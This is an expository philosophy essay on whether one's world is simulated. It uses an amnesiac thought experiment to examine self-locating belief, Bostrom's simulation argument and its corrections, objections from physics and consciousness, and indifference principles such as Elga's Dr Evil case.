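# Reasoning about whether one's world is simulated, from general knowledge and without knowing one's origin

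## What does the reasoner know, and what is it trying to find out?

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live inside a computer simulation. If it is true, we are simulated observers, conscious beings whose minds and surroundings run on a computer. Unsimulated observers live at the base level, the level of reality that is not itself a simulation. Much of the present debate goes back to *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), which argues that at least one of three claims is true: our species will very probably die out before it can simulate its own past, civilisations with that ability hardly ever use it, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. How far to accept this argument depends partly on physics and computing. It also depends on an epistemological question: how much of our ordinary knowledge can we still rely on when we doubt the nature of our own surroundings?

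Mara, an imaginary woman, wakes in a closed room with bare walls, a table and a lamp. She remembers the content of a scientific education. She knows that no signal travels faster than light, that the universe is billions of years old, how neurons pass on a charge, what a computer does and roughly how physics limits it. She remembers no lectures, teachers or childhood, and she does not know her own name or how she came to be in the room. What should she believe about whether the room is simulated?

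### What Mara has and what she lacks

Mara still has her general knowledge of the laws of nature, computing, brains and cosmology, which includes nothing about any particular person or place. She has lost her particular knowledge, so she has no information about her own history, her body's origins, the building around her, or her place in the wider world. She also has her present observations: the look of the walls, the light of the lamp, the feel of the table, and the absence of her memories. An ordinary reader has all three kinds of information and rarely needs to tell them apart.

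Mara observes what look like two hands, and she would observe the same thing whether they were flesh or the output of a program. The claim "I have two hands of flesh and bone" goes beyond that observation. An ordinary person would support it with particular knowledge gathered over a lifetime, such as facts about their birth, parents, doctors and broken fingers, but Mara has no such knowledge.

The split between general and particular knowledge follows a contrast in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (Birch 2012). Birch asked how anyone could trust evidence about the physical limits of computation while treating evidence about their own physical constitution as worthless. He was criticizing an argument addressed to ordinary people, who seem to have plenty of both kinds of evidence. Mara is a useful test case because science is all she has, so she ignores no evidence by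 reasoning from it alone. We can therefore ask what follows from science before asking whether the rest of us are entitled to reason as she does.

An ordinary person's knowledge of physics rests on particular episodes, such as reading a textbook, seeing an experiment, or learning from a teacher they had reason to trust. Mara has the knowledge without any such episodes. She can state the speed of light, for example, but cannot check who put that figure in her head.

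### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Mara might have credence 0.5 that the lamp will still be burning in an hour, and credence very near 1 that water contains hydrogen. A conditional credence is the credence she gives to one claim on the supposition that another is true. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the definition is

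Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E).

Suppose Mara starts with credence 0.2 that the room is below ground. She thinks the walls would be cold with probability 0.9 if it is below ground and 0.3 if it is above. She touches a wall and finds it cold. Before she touched it, her credence was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in "below ground and cold" and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in "above ground and cold", so her credence in cold walls was 0.42. Her credence that the room is below ground, given cold walls, was therefore 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating, she should adopt 0.43 as her new credence if all she has learned is that the walls are cold.

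The same calculation can be done in odds. Mara began at odds of 1 to 4 for "below ground". Cold walls are three times as likely below ground as above it, so the odds rise to 3 to 4. Evidence changes a credence only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. If simulated and unsimulated rooms are equally likely to contain a table, seeing a table doesn't change Mara's odds of being simulated. Her amnesia could change them if she thought that simulators produce people with a science degree and no memory of their past more often than accidents and illnesses do. That evidence would be specific to her story and wouldn't apply to anyone else, so the case works best on the assumption that her condition is equally likely whether or not she is simulated.

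Mara's prior was 0.2, her credence before she took the cold into account. Priors are relative to a piece of evidence, so if she next hears traffic through the ceiling, her prior for that is 0.43. Taking away the traffic, then the cold, then the sight of the room, and finally the physics and cosmology would leave the ur-prior, the credences a reasoner holds before any evidence. Nobody has ever been in that state. The ur-prior is a reconstructed starting point that, combined with all of a person's evidence, yields the credences that person ought to have now. People can usually ignore it, because their shared evidence outweighs differences in where they began. It is harder to ignore when the hypotheses being compared predict nearly the same evidence.

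### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

Mara's ignorance comes in two kinds. She may not know whether reality contains simulated observers. Even if she knew exactly how many there were, she might not know whether she was one of them.

The standard account of the difference comes from Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, where he borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry that is much like Mara's case. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, and he still does not know who or where he is. He can use the books to narrow down what kind of world he lives in, but he cannot learn from them alone that he is on aisle five of floor six. Lewis compares such learning to a portable map that is accurate but has no dot marking its own location, so its reader cannot find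 out from it where he is.

Lewis's example of two gods answers the objection that Lingens might just need better books. The gods inhabit one world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Each lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is.

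Philosophers represent such beliefs using centred worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes a centred world as a triple: a world, a time, and an individual who exists in that world at that time. "World" here means the whole of reality, including the base level and every simulation running in it, so a simulated person and her simulators share a world. "Some observers are simulated" is a belief about what the world is like, so it is either true for everyone living in that world at the same time or false for all of them. "I am simulated" is a self-locating belief, since it may be true of one inhabitant and false of her neighbour.

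Suppose Mara takes only two worlds seriously. World A contains no simulations and one person in a state like hers. World B contains two such people, of whom one is simulated. With the time held fixed, she has three centred worlds to consider, and she might spread her credence over them like this:

| Centred world | Are there simulated observers? | Is she simulated? | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, its only such person | No | No | 0.6 |
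| World B, the unsimulated person | Yes | No | 0.2 |
| World B, the simulated person | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |

Her credence that simulated observers exist is 0.4, and her credence that she is one of them is 0.2. Her credence that she is simulated, given that she lives in B, is therefore 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If she later worked out from physics that she must live in B, and learned nothing else, this discovery about the world would raise her credence that she is simulated from 0.2 to 0.5.

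It could do so only because she already had a view on how to divide the 0.4 between the two people in B. Physics did not supply that view. She could have put 0.39 on being the unsimulated one and 0.01 on being the simulated one without contradicting any law of nature, and the same discovery would then have left her with a credence of 0.025 that she was simulated. The indifference principle, which is much disputed, would set the division by the share of such observers who are simulated. She needs some rule of this kind, and most of the philosophical argument depends on it. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, treats the wider field, anthropic reasoning, as the attempt to assign credences to both sorts of hypothesis at once, especially where one world holds several observers with the same evidence.

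Lingens might be able to solve his problem in a way that may not be open to Mara. He knows what his perceptual situation is like from the inside, and Lewis points out that he may learn that exactly one person in the world is in that situation, Rudolf Lingens on floor six. He would then know that he is that person. Mara's science doesn't include anyone's name, so she can't find out who she is from it. And if World B is her world and the two people in it see rooms that look alike, any description she can give of her situation fits both of them.

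Lewis thought that nearly all of ordinary probability theory survives the move to centred worlds. One replaces the space of worlds with the space of centred worlds, and "all else is just as before". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is too quick. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, yet a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon should no longer be certain of that at noon. Several repairs have been proposed, with no agreement on which is best. The problem mostly doesn't affect Mara's main question, because whether she is simulated does not change from one minute to the next as the time does. The problem would return if someone could copy her into a computer while she sat thinking.

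Some philosophers doubt that self-locating beliefs form a special category. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever compare Perry's examples with the puzzle of someone who knows Superman and Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man. They argue that differences in what people are able to do explain the differences in behaviour that others attribute to self-locating belief. The Encyclopedia answers that the comparison might show that we need no new theory of propositions, but would still leave a distinctive kind of belief to explain. Mara doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her reasoning requires only that "there are simulated observers" and "I am one" can receive different credences, as they do in the table.

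### Doubt and probability

People worried that their surroundings might not be what they seem long before computers existed. In the seventeenth century René Descartes imagined a demon with the power to deceive him about everything he perceived, and modern philosophers often substitute a brain kept alive in a vat and fed artificial signals. Such stories are hard to refute because experience that a story predicts with certainty cannot count against it. If a sceptical story S guarantees exactly the experience E that one is having, then Cr(S | E) = Cr(S) / Cr(E), where Cr is one's credence, and this can never be smaller than Cr(S).

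But this gives no reason to think the demon story likely. If a reasoner starts with a credence of one in a billion that there is a demon, and their experience was fairly probable anyway, their credence afterwards should still be about one in a billion. Descartes' doubt shows only that a certain error is possible. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *1% Skepticism*, defends a credence of about 1% that some radically sceptical scenario obtains, with simulation as one candidate among several. The demon story alone would not make it inconsistent to prefer a credence of 0.01%.

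In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says he starts by assuming that things are roughly as we take them to be, rather than by suspending belief and demanding a reason to restore it. He then argues that our beliefs about future technology give us empirical grounds for revising some of our other beliefs. If only a tiny fraction of human-like observers were simulated, we could not be completely certain that we were not among them, but in his view this would be of little interest. He is interested in the case where the fraction is large. Birch, who rejects the argument, agrees that its novelty lies in this appeal to empirical evidence.

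Mara's starting point is between those of Descartes' doubter and Bostrom's reader. The doubter sets aside everything that can be doubted, including science, while the reader starts with both scientific knowledge and knowledge of their own history. Mara has only the scientific knowledge. Much of the issue is whether this position is stable, which depends on three questions.

1. What does her general knowledge imply? If physics and computing make it likely that simulated observers vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, that seems to bear on which she is, though how strongly depends on the rule that links the numbers to her credence.
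2. Is the self-locating prior she needs a coherent one? She must be confident about the science while leaving entirely open which observer she is. Mara is in that state through misfortune. The rest of us could reach it only by setting aside what we know about ourselves, and our scientific evidence may not survive the operation, since we acquired it through our own eyes, schools and instruments.
3. Must she give up more than her memories? If the room is simulated, the physics in her head may describe the simulation and not the base level where the computer stands. She would then have reason to distrust the very science that led her to take simulation seriously, and might have to fall back on the ur-prior. Carlsmith thinks that simulation arguments do better without empirical assumptions in any case, which would make the loss of the science less damaging than it looks and the choice of starting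 credences a good deal more important.

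## What does general science suggest about the number of simulated observers?

Mara can use her physics and neuroscience to estimate what a civilisation could do, though not what it will choose to do. Bostrom made that estimate in 2003 by comparing the computing power a human mind needs with the computing power matter can supply. He assumed substrate-independence without trying to prove it. This is the thesis that conscious states can arise in many kinds of physical system, silicon as well as nerve tissue, provided the system carries out the right computations. He needs only a modest version, on which a computer would have experiences if it copied the brain's computations in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

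### The cost of a history

Researchers can estimate the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in two ways. One starts with the part of the retina that enhances contrast, which they understand well enough to reproduce on a computer, and scales up to about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. The other multiplies the number of synapses by how often they fire, which gives 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second. Simulating the senses adds little, since a person takes in at most about 10^8 bits per second.

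The engineer Eric Drexler outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. For a computer with the mass of a large planet, Bostrom uses a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second, based only on mechanisms that engineers already understand. The theoretical limit is far higher, at 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a single kilogram according to the physicist Seth Lloyd, but the argument doesn't rely on it.

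Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate the whole mental history of humanity by assuming 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year, which gives 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, the total should be between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom printed 10^33 to 10^36, which is fifteen times too low and looks like a slip. Correcting it reduces the number of human histories the planet-sized computer can run in one second from between a million and a billion to between about 67,000 and 67 million. This makes little difference to the argument, because even at the lowest of these rates one machine would run two trillion histories a year.

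Mara doesn't know how many people have ever lived, but she can calculate how much computation a single life would take. Simulating fifty years at the higher brain estimate takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so the same computer could run more than six thousand trillion such lives every second.

### What a simulation can leave out

These estimates cover only brains. Bostrom accepts that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without radically new physics. His simulators need only enough detail in the surroundings to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store a distant galaxy as a compressed summary of what telescopes will show. The program may need to simulate tables and houses in inhabited places continuously, but it can generate microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope. Computers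 are an exception because their users can check results that depend on hidden small-scale events. The simulation may therefore have to track every logic element in every machine, though this would take little of a planet-sized computer's capacity. If someone noticed an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

Chalmers (2022), in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, is more cautious about these shortcuts. If nobody watches a bowl of ice melt, a program may need to calculate only the water's temperature a day later. If somebody films the bowl for later analysis, the program needs a far more detailed model. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and a simplified hurricane would leave subtly wrong traces that a scientist could in principle detect. Chalmers suspects that most systems leave such traces, so simulating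 the surroundings could take much more computation than Bostrom allows. Even if the surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the planet-sized computer would still simulate at least 67 histories a second.

Simulating one woman in a bare room would take far less computing power than simulating a full human history. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating a single mind takes 10^15 to 10^20 operations per second, and simulating every atom in the observable universe takes more than 10^80. It infers that simulations that need less computing power should outnumber those that need more, though they may be worse at controlling glitches. But a full history contains about 100 billion people, so, as Bostrom points out, simulations of a single life would have to be about 100 billion times as common as full histories before most simulated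 people lived in them. And if brains account for most of the computation, simulating fewer people saves almost no computation per person.

### From computing power to a fraction

An observer class is a set of observers that one knows one belongs to. Bostrom uses the class of everyone with human-type experiences. If the class has R simulated members for each unsimulated one, the fraction that is simulated is f = R / (R + 1). For example, if R is 99, f is 0.99.

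To find R, consider an average civilisation. H people live in it before it becomes "posthuman", Bostrom's word for a civilisation that has acquired most of the technology that physical law can be shown to allow. A share p of civilisations get that far. Of those, a share i are interested in running ancestor-simulations, which are simulations of their own earlier history, and these run N each on average. Each ancestor-simulation contains another H people. The average civilisation therefore contributes H unsimulated people and p × i × N × H simulated ones. Dividing the second number by the first gives

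R = p × i × N,

and so

f = (p × i × N) / (p × i × N + 1).

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives to the posthuman stage (p), that one in a thousand of the survivors is interested in running simulations (i), and that each of these runs a billion (N). Then R, the ratio of simulated to unsimulated observers, is 10,000, and f, the fraction of all observers who are simulated, is about 0.9999. If N stayed at a billion, p × i would have to fall to one in a billion for f to drop to a half.

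If N is enormous, the formula leads to Bostrom's three alternatives, at least one of which must be true:

1. p is close to 0, so almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage.
2. i is close to 0, so almost none of those that do are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f is close to 1, so almost everyone with human-type experiences is simulated.

The computing estimates give Mara only an upper limit on N, because a civilisation may run far fewer simulations than it could. Bostrom deals with this by counting a civilisation as interested only if it, or some individuals in it, want to run a significant number and have the resources to do so. Most of the uncertainty about motives is then uncertainty about i.

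The first possibility is less bleak than it sounds, since a civilisation could stay near our level for a very long time, or collapse into small primitive societies, without dying out soon. The second requires posthuman civilisations to be strikingly uniform. Even if most posthumans believed ancestor-simulations were cruel, a few wealthy dissenters could run trillions of them unless somebody enforced a ban. Perhaps posthumans everywhere lose interest because they have better science and more direct ways of producing pleasure. The website *The Simulation Argument* mentions another possible deterrent, Greene's claim that a civilisation that creates simulations risks termination. That risk could matter to every civilisation that suspected it was simulated, whatever its morals or tastes, so it is at least the kind of reason that could produce such uniformity.

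Bostrom's usual wording replaces the third possibility with "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which requires the indifference principle. Chalmers objects that the reworded conclusion doesn't strictly follow even with that principle. If either A or B is true, and C is likely given B, it doesn't follow that either A is true or C is likely. It does follow that we should have high credence in C, supposing A is false, and Carlsmith takes this to be what Bostrom meant.

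### The trouble with averages

The formula contains a mathematical error that went unnoticed until *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrected it. Carlsmith illustrates the error with two civilisations. Civilisation A has 10 people before it matures, then runs 1,000 simulations of 10 people each. Civilisation B has a billion people and runs none. Half the civilisations mature, all of those that mature run simulations, and N is 1,000, so the formula gives R = 500 and f = 500/501, or about 99.8%. But only 10,000 of the slightly more than a billion people are simulated, so the true fraction is about 1 in 100,000.

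The mistake is in H. The average population of the two civilisations is about 500 million, and the formula in effect puts 500 million people into each of A's simulations, which really hold 10. One can correct it by writing H_s for the average early population of the civilisations that run simulations, keeping H for the average over all civilisations, and setting

R = p × i × N × (H_s / H).

This holds as long as more populous simulating civilisations do not tend to run more or fewer simulations than less populous ones. In the example, H_s / H is about 1 in 50 million, and R drops from 500 to about 0.00001.

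Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent repairs. The first adds the assumption that H_s is not astronomically smaller than the early populations of civilisations that never simulate. In their worked version, the argument still holds if the gap is as large as a million-fold. If simulating civilisations have at least 100 billion people before they mature, the others would have to average more than 100 million billion to exceed that gap. A world with a steady population of 20 billion would take five million generations, or some 100 million years, to produce that many people, and Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would have matured or died out well before then. If N were a trillion and p × i were one in a thousand, R would still be 1,000 after division by a million.

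The second repair narrows the observer class. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first 1 MHz processor, and considers only the person ranked one billionth. A history contains at most one such person, however long it lasts, so civilisation B's huge population no longer dominates the count. The repair works if a fair share of the histories that lead to simulations contain such a person, and if nothing else about that person's situation shows that they are unsimulated. Such evidence is conceivable. For example, if we knew that every simulating civilisation began running ancestor-simulations within a year of its first 1 MHz processor, and that simulators shut down any simulated civilisation that lagged a few years behind, then our own several decades without ancestor-simulations would count against our being simulated.

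An ordinary reader can use either repair, but Mara can use only the first, because she doesn't know when she was born or how long ago anyone built a fast processor. She has to rely on a general claim about how populations vary between civilisations, and the science she knows provides little direct evidence for it.

*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* contends that both repaired versions still contain serious errors, found in an attempt to put them into formal logic, and that they seem impressive partly because they describe magnitudes in vague words. The complaint about vagueness is fair. "Close to zero" might suggest one in a hundred, but with that value of p, R would still be ten billion if N were a trillion and every mature civilisation ran simulations. On the same assumptions, p would have to be no more than one in a trillion for f to be at most a half.

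### Sim blockers

Chalmers thinks Bostrom's list of alternatives is too short. He uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent simulated humanlike beings from becoming the majority. Bostrom's first two possibilities are sim blockers, and Chalmers adds several that Bostrom either rules out by assumption or leaves out of the formula.

| Sim blocker | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Intelligent simulated beings are impossible | R is zero |
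| Conscious simulated beings are impossible | R is zero, because an observer has to be conscious |
| Simulations take too much computing power | N is small |
| Simulators avoid creating conscious beings | Simulations may be common, but few contain observers |
| Civilisations die out before they can simulate | p is close to 0 |
| Civilisations choose not to simulate | i is close to 0 |
| Civilisations create more unsimulated humanlike beings than simulated ones | R is below 1, though Bostrom's formula may give a high figure |
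| We are alone, and happen never to simulate | R is zero, with no need for a rule that holds across civilisations |

Posthumans might re-enact their history with living people on terraformed planets, or build robots with human-type experiences, and Bostrom's formula includes neither group. Simulated people would presumably take far fewer resources to make than planets full of living ones, which is a reason to expect more of them, but as Chalmers says, that is a substantive further assumption. The last blocker in the table weakens the requirement that civilisations all behave alike, because it is much easier to believe that one civilisation would lose interest in its ancestors than that a million all would.

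The blocker about consciousness concerns Bostrom's starting assumption. *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* (Summers and Arvan, 2021) develops it from two theories of mind. Panpsychists hold that conscious or proto-conscious properties are fundamental features of the physical world, like mass and charge. Panqualityists hold that qualities such as redness pervade the physical world and that conscious beings come to experience them. On either theory, consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of as well as what it computes.

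The brain has been compared to a mercury thermometer, which registers heat when its mercury expands. A digital program can represent each degree of expansion with a string of ones and zeros, but nothing in the computer expands. Recent neuroscience suggests that brains, too, work partly through continuously varying quantities, including the size of nerve impulses and the electromagnetic fields around cells. If experience depends on such quantities being physically present, a digital copy of a brain might have no experiences, or only incoherent ones. An analogue computer that reproduced all the relevant quantities might itself be a brain.

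That would leave living brains wired to a simulated world, as in the film *The Matrix*. Summers and Arvan doubt that posthumans would create many such brains with lives like ours, because people who enter virtual worlds mostly want magic and adventure, and ordinary lives contain much tedium and suffering.

This argument depends more on metaphysics than on neuroscience. A digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity as finely as its memory allows, so graded nerve signals by themselves show only that a simulation may need more detail. The case against digital minds also requires the claim that experience depends on the continuous quantity itself and not an approximation, and Summers and Arvan do not commit to either of the theories that would support this claim. They do show that substrate-independence is seriously uncertain. More computing power cannot reduce that uncertainty, and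 if digital minds are not conscious, there are no simulated observers, however many histories are simulated.

### Physical and logical limits

*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) is the most direct recent challenge to the computing estimates. Vazza, an astrophysicist, starts from the principle that information is physical. The holographic principle limits the information in a region of space to about one bit for each Planck area of its boundary, the area of a square whose sides are the smallest length in current physics. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, which rises with the computer's temperature. Together, these limits give the minimum energy needed for a simulation of a given size and resolution.

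Vazza calculates the energy needed in three cases. Simulating the visible universe at the finest scale would take more energy than the universe contains. For the Earth alone at that scale, storing the starting state would take as much energy as converting a whole globular cluster of stars into energy would release, and each further step of the simulation would take about as much again. The third case is an Earth simulated at the coarsest resolution that would agree with experiment. He sets that resolution using the energy of very high-energy neutrinos that pass through the planet, some of which the IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects. Storing this version would take only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. But he finds that running it at a useful speed would be impossible, even for a computer made from a black hole.

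Bostrom replies that Vazza calculated the resources for the wrong kind of simulation, since the simulation argument never required a complete one. The post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* makes the same objection, and *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* proposes a program that computes events only as observers need them. Vazza's first two cases do not affect Bostrom's estimate, which already assumed that not every particle would be simulated. The third is more relevant, since it allows for missing detail. But Vazza applies his coarser resolution throughout the planet, and people at the South Pole see only the detector's readings. A program could generate those readings without following any neutrino through the rock. It would have to keep them consistent with everything else that physicists measure,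 which again raises Chalmers's worry about traces. Bostrom expects superintelligent software to patch any inconsistencies, but he doesn't estimate how much computation that software would need.

Similar replies apply to a result by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on whether classical computers can efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Some newspapers took their work as proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the measurements.

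Vazza's results apply only to simulators who share our physics, because the limits on heat, memory and speed that he uses come from the world we observe. He acknowledges that a universe with very different properties could simulate ours. Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second for a planet-mass computer also assumes our kind of matter.

An objection from logic might hold whatever the simulators' physics was like. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) distinguishes between simulation from within, where a programmer exactly simulates part of the universe that contains the computer, and simulation from without, where the programmer is outside the simulated world. A computer that had to simulate its entire universe would have to simulate itself, including the simulation it was running. Leaving the computer out of the simulation removes that difficulty, and ancestor-simulations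 leave out far more than the computer.

Undecidability, another logical worry, does not show that our world can't be simulated. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If our physics is rich enough to contain questions of this kind, no algorithm can answer every question about our world. That would not prevent an algorithm from running it, because running a process is easier than predicting everything about it. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, runs on any home computer, although no program can answer every question about how its patterns will eventually turn out. To rule out an algorithm running our world, the objection would need a physical process that no program could carry out. Even then, simulators would need to supply only what observers see of that process, and a program can produce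 any finite record of observations.

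## Should belief that one is simulated match the share of observers who are?

Suppose Mara's science convinced her that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. To reach a belief about herself, she would still need a rule linking that count to her credence. Bostrom proposed one in 2003, the bland indifference principle. It applies when a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated ones. Your credence that you are simulated should then be x. With f for the fraction, as before,

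Cr(I am simulated | f = x) = x.

Birch notes in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* that the case for this principle is independent of the case for Bostrom's three alternatives. A person could accept the principle while thinking that no civilisation will ever run an ancestor-simulation, or reject it while expecting trillions of them.

### Ten people in white rooms

Carlsmith describes a case in which the principle looks hard to deny. You wake in a white room with the number 3 written on your hand. According to a sign, which you trust completely, God created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person and put each in a white room with an identical sign. God then drew the numbers 1 to 10 from a hat, one for each person, and wrote them on their hands. Nobody else exists.

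Before you look at your hand, the principle gives you a credence of 0.9 that you are simulated. A simulated person has one chance in ten of getting the 3, and so does the unsimulated person. By Bayes' rule,

Cr(simulated | 3) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9.

The ten people have ten different experiences, and each should still be 90% confident of being simulated. But if God rigged the draw so that the unsimulated person got the 3 half the time, each simulated person would get it one time in eighteen. Seeing the 3 would then lower your confidence that you are simulated to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05), or 50%.

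Under Bayes' rule, seeing the 3 leaves a credence of 90% unchanged, but it would also leave a credence of 1% unchanged, so the 90% has to be justified some other way. Carlsmith therefore separates two claims. The first is about the credence you should have if you know only that you belong to a certain observer class and what fraction of it is simulated. The second, admissibility, is that the rest of your evidence doesn't change this credence.

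### Bostrom's reasons for starting from the share

Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of "junk" DNA that has no noticeable effects and no known link to anything observable. If x% of people carry it, anyone who has not taken a gene test should be x% confident of carrying it. This holds even though carriers and non-carriers have different minds and lives, as any two people do. The comparison is persuasive partly because we know that some stretches of DNA make little difference to how people live, but nobody has compared simulated lives with unsimulated ones.

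Some people object that we might belong to a very early generation, before any simulated people exist. Bostrom also appeals to bets to answer this. If everyone with experiences like ours bet that they were in a very early generation, almost everyone would lose, and if they all bet the opposite, almost everyone would win. But this argument helps only people who have no relevant information about their own case. If everyone bet on being right-handed, most would win, but a left-handed person would still be foolish to join in.

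In an exchange with Schwitzgebel, Bostrom (2011) gave a third argument. If we knew that 100% of people with our observations were simulated, we could deduce that we were too, so our credence should plausibly approach certainty as the fraction, f, approaches 100%. This is a good argument for a high credence when f is close enough to 1, but a weaker argument that our credence should equal f. If our experiences were 1,000 times as likely in an unsimulated life as in a simulated one, our credence in being simulated should be about 9% at f = 0.99 and about 99.9% at f = 0.999999. It still approaches certainty as f approaches 1, as Bostrom requires, but it can be far below f before then.

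### Dr Evil and his duplicate

A more ambitious defence of indifference starts with people whose experiences are exactly alike. Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), imagines Dr Evil in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences always match his, so both are reading the message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga thinks Dr Evil should surrender, because he should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil.

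Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres cannot tell their situations apart. His principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. Without the restriction to a single possible world, you would have to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to the life of a brain in a vat with the same experiences in some other world, which Elga calls absurd. The principle applies only once you believe that your world contains somebody else in your state, so you can still give Descartes' demon a credence of one in a billion.

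His argument concerns a man called Al, who knows that researchers will duplicate him and his surroundings while he sleeps, and that he and the duplicate will wake in indistinguishable states. Let q be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al.

Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate whichever way it lands. The toss doesn't affect who Al is, so q should stay the same. Elga then makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes.

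1. His credence in heads should be 0.1, since he knew the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should also be 0.1, because the researchers make the duplicate in either case.
3. His credence in heads should still be 0.1 given that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

From the first two claims, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1q, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − q). The third claim then becomes

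0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is q = 0.5.

Elga supports the third claim with a variation in which the researchers let only one of the two wake. If the coin landed heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma, and tails reverses this. Whoever wakes can work out that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is what the third claim supposes. Elga thinks that this person has gained no information about the toss, because somebody was going to wake in this state however the coin landed. His credence in heads should remain at 0.1.

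One could object that the man who wakes remembers being Al as a child, so he should trust his memory and conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. But whoever wakes will have those memories, so Al could predict the night before that the person who woke would be sure of heads, even though heads had only a 10% chance. Elga says that we should trust our memories unless we have beliefs that defeat them, and Al has such beliefs. Similarly, Dr Evil can trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr Evil while doubting that he is Dr Evil.

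Elga extends the argument to any pair of similar centred worlds by considering what credences a person should have supposing they are in one of the two. If ten people in one world are in indistinguishable states, each should therefore have a credence of one in ten in being any particular one of them. If nine of the ten are simulated, each should be 90% confident of being simulated. In the white rooms, this reasoning applies before people look at their hands, and Bayes' rule gives the credences they should have after looking.

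### Does the coma case prove it?

The third claim may assume what it is meant to prove. Suppose that Al would be 90% confident of being Al if both men woke. Given the supposition in the third claim, his credence in heads would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. Waking in the coma case would then be evidence about the coin, because Al already thinks he is more likely to be the man who wakes after heads. Elga can say that waking carries no information only if Al is not already more confident of being one man than the other, which is the point in dispute. Still, the argument shows that such confidence would require Al to move from the coin's known 10% chance of heads to 50% because of an experience he expected somebody to have however the coin landed.

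In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson rejects the step for another reason. Al wakes with sensations and stray thoughts that he couldn't have predicted. He has no evidence that they bear on whether he is Al, but he doesn't know that they are irrelevant either. Weatherson thinks that Al's credence in heads may therefore become less definite, even though he has no reason to raise or lower it.

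Weatherson's argument relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty, which he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A spin of a fair roulette wheel involves risk, since we have good reason to assign each slot a definite probability. Keynes thought that whether there would be a European war, or what copper would cost in twenty years, was uncertain, meaning that there was no basis for calculating a probability. Weatherson objects that indifference principles turn ignorance into a precise guide to action.

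Weatherson illustrates this with Mack, a gambler who rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number in a race of six. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses. Her credence that he rolled a 2 is one in six. She then hears that Mack has won, so he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks her belief about the die becomes as uncertain as her belief about the horse, and that Al's belief about the coin likewise becomes as uncertain as his belief about who he is. A defender of precise credences would tell Jane to stay at one in six, so the example will mostly persuade people who already think a single probability can't represent some kinds of ignorance.

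Weatherson would represent such ignorance with a set of probabilities. Al's credence that he is Al might cover everything from 0.2 to 0.8, and his credence that he is the duplicate would cover the same range. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving each a probability of exactly one half.

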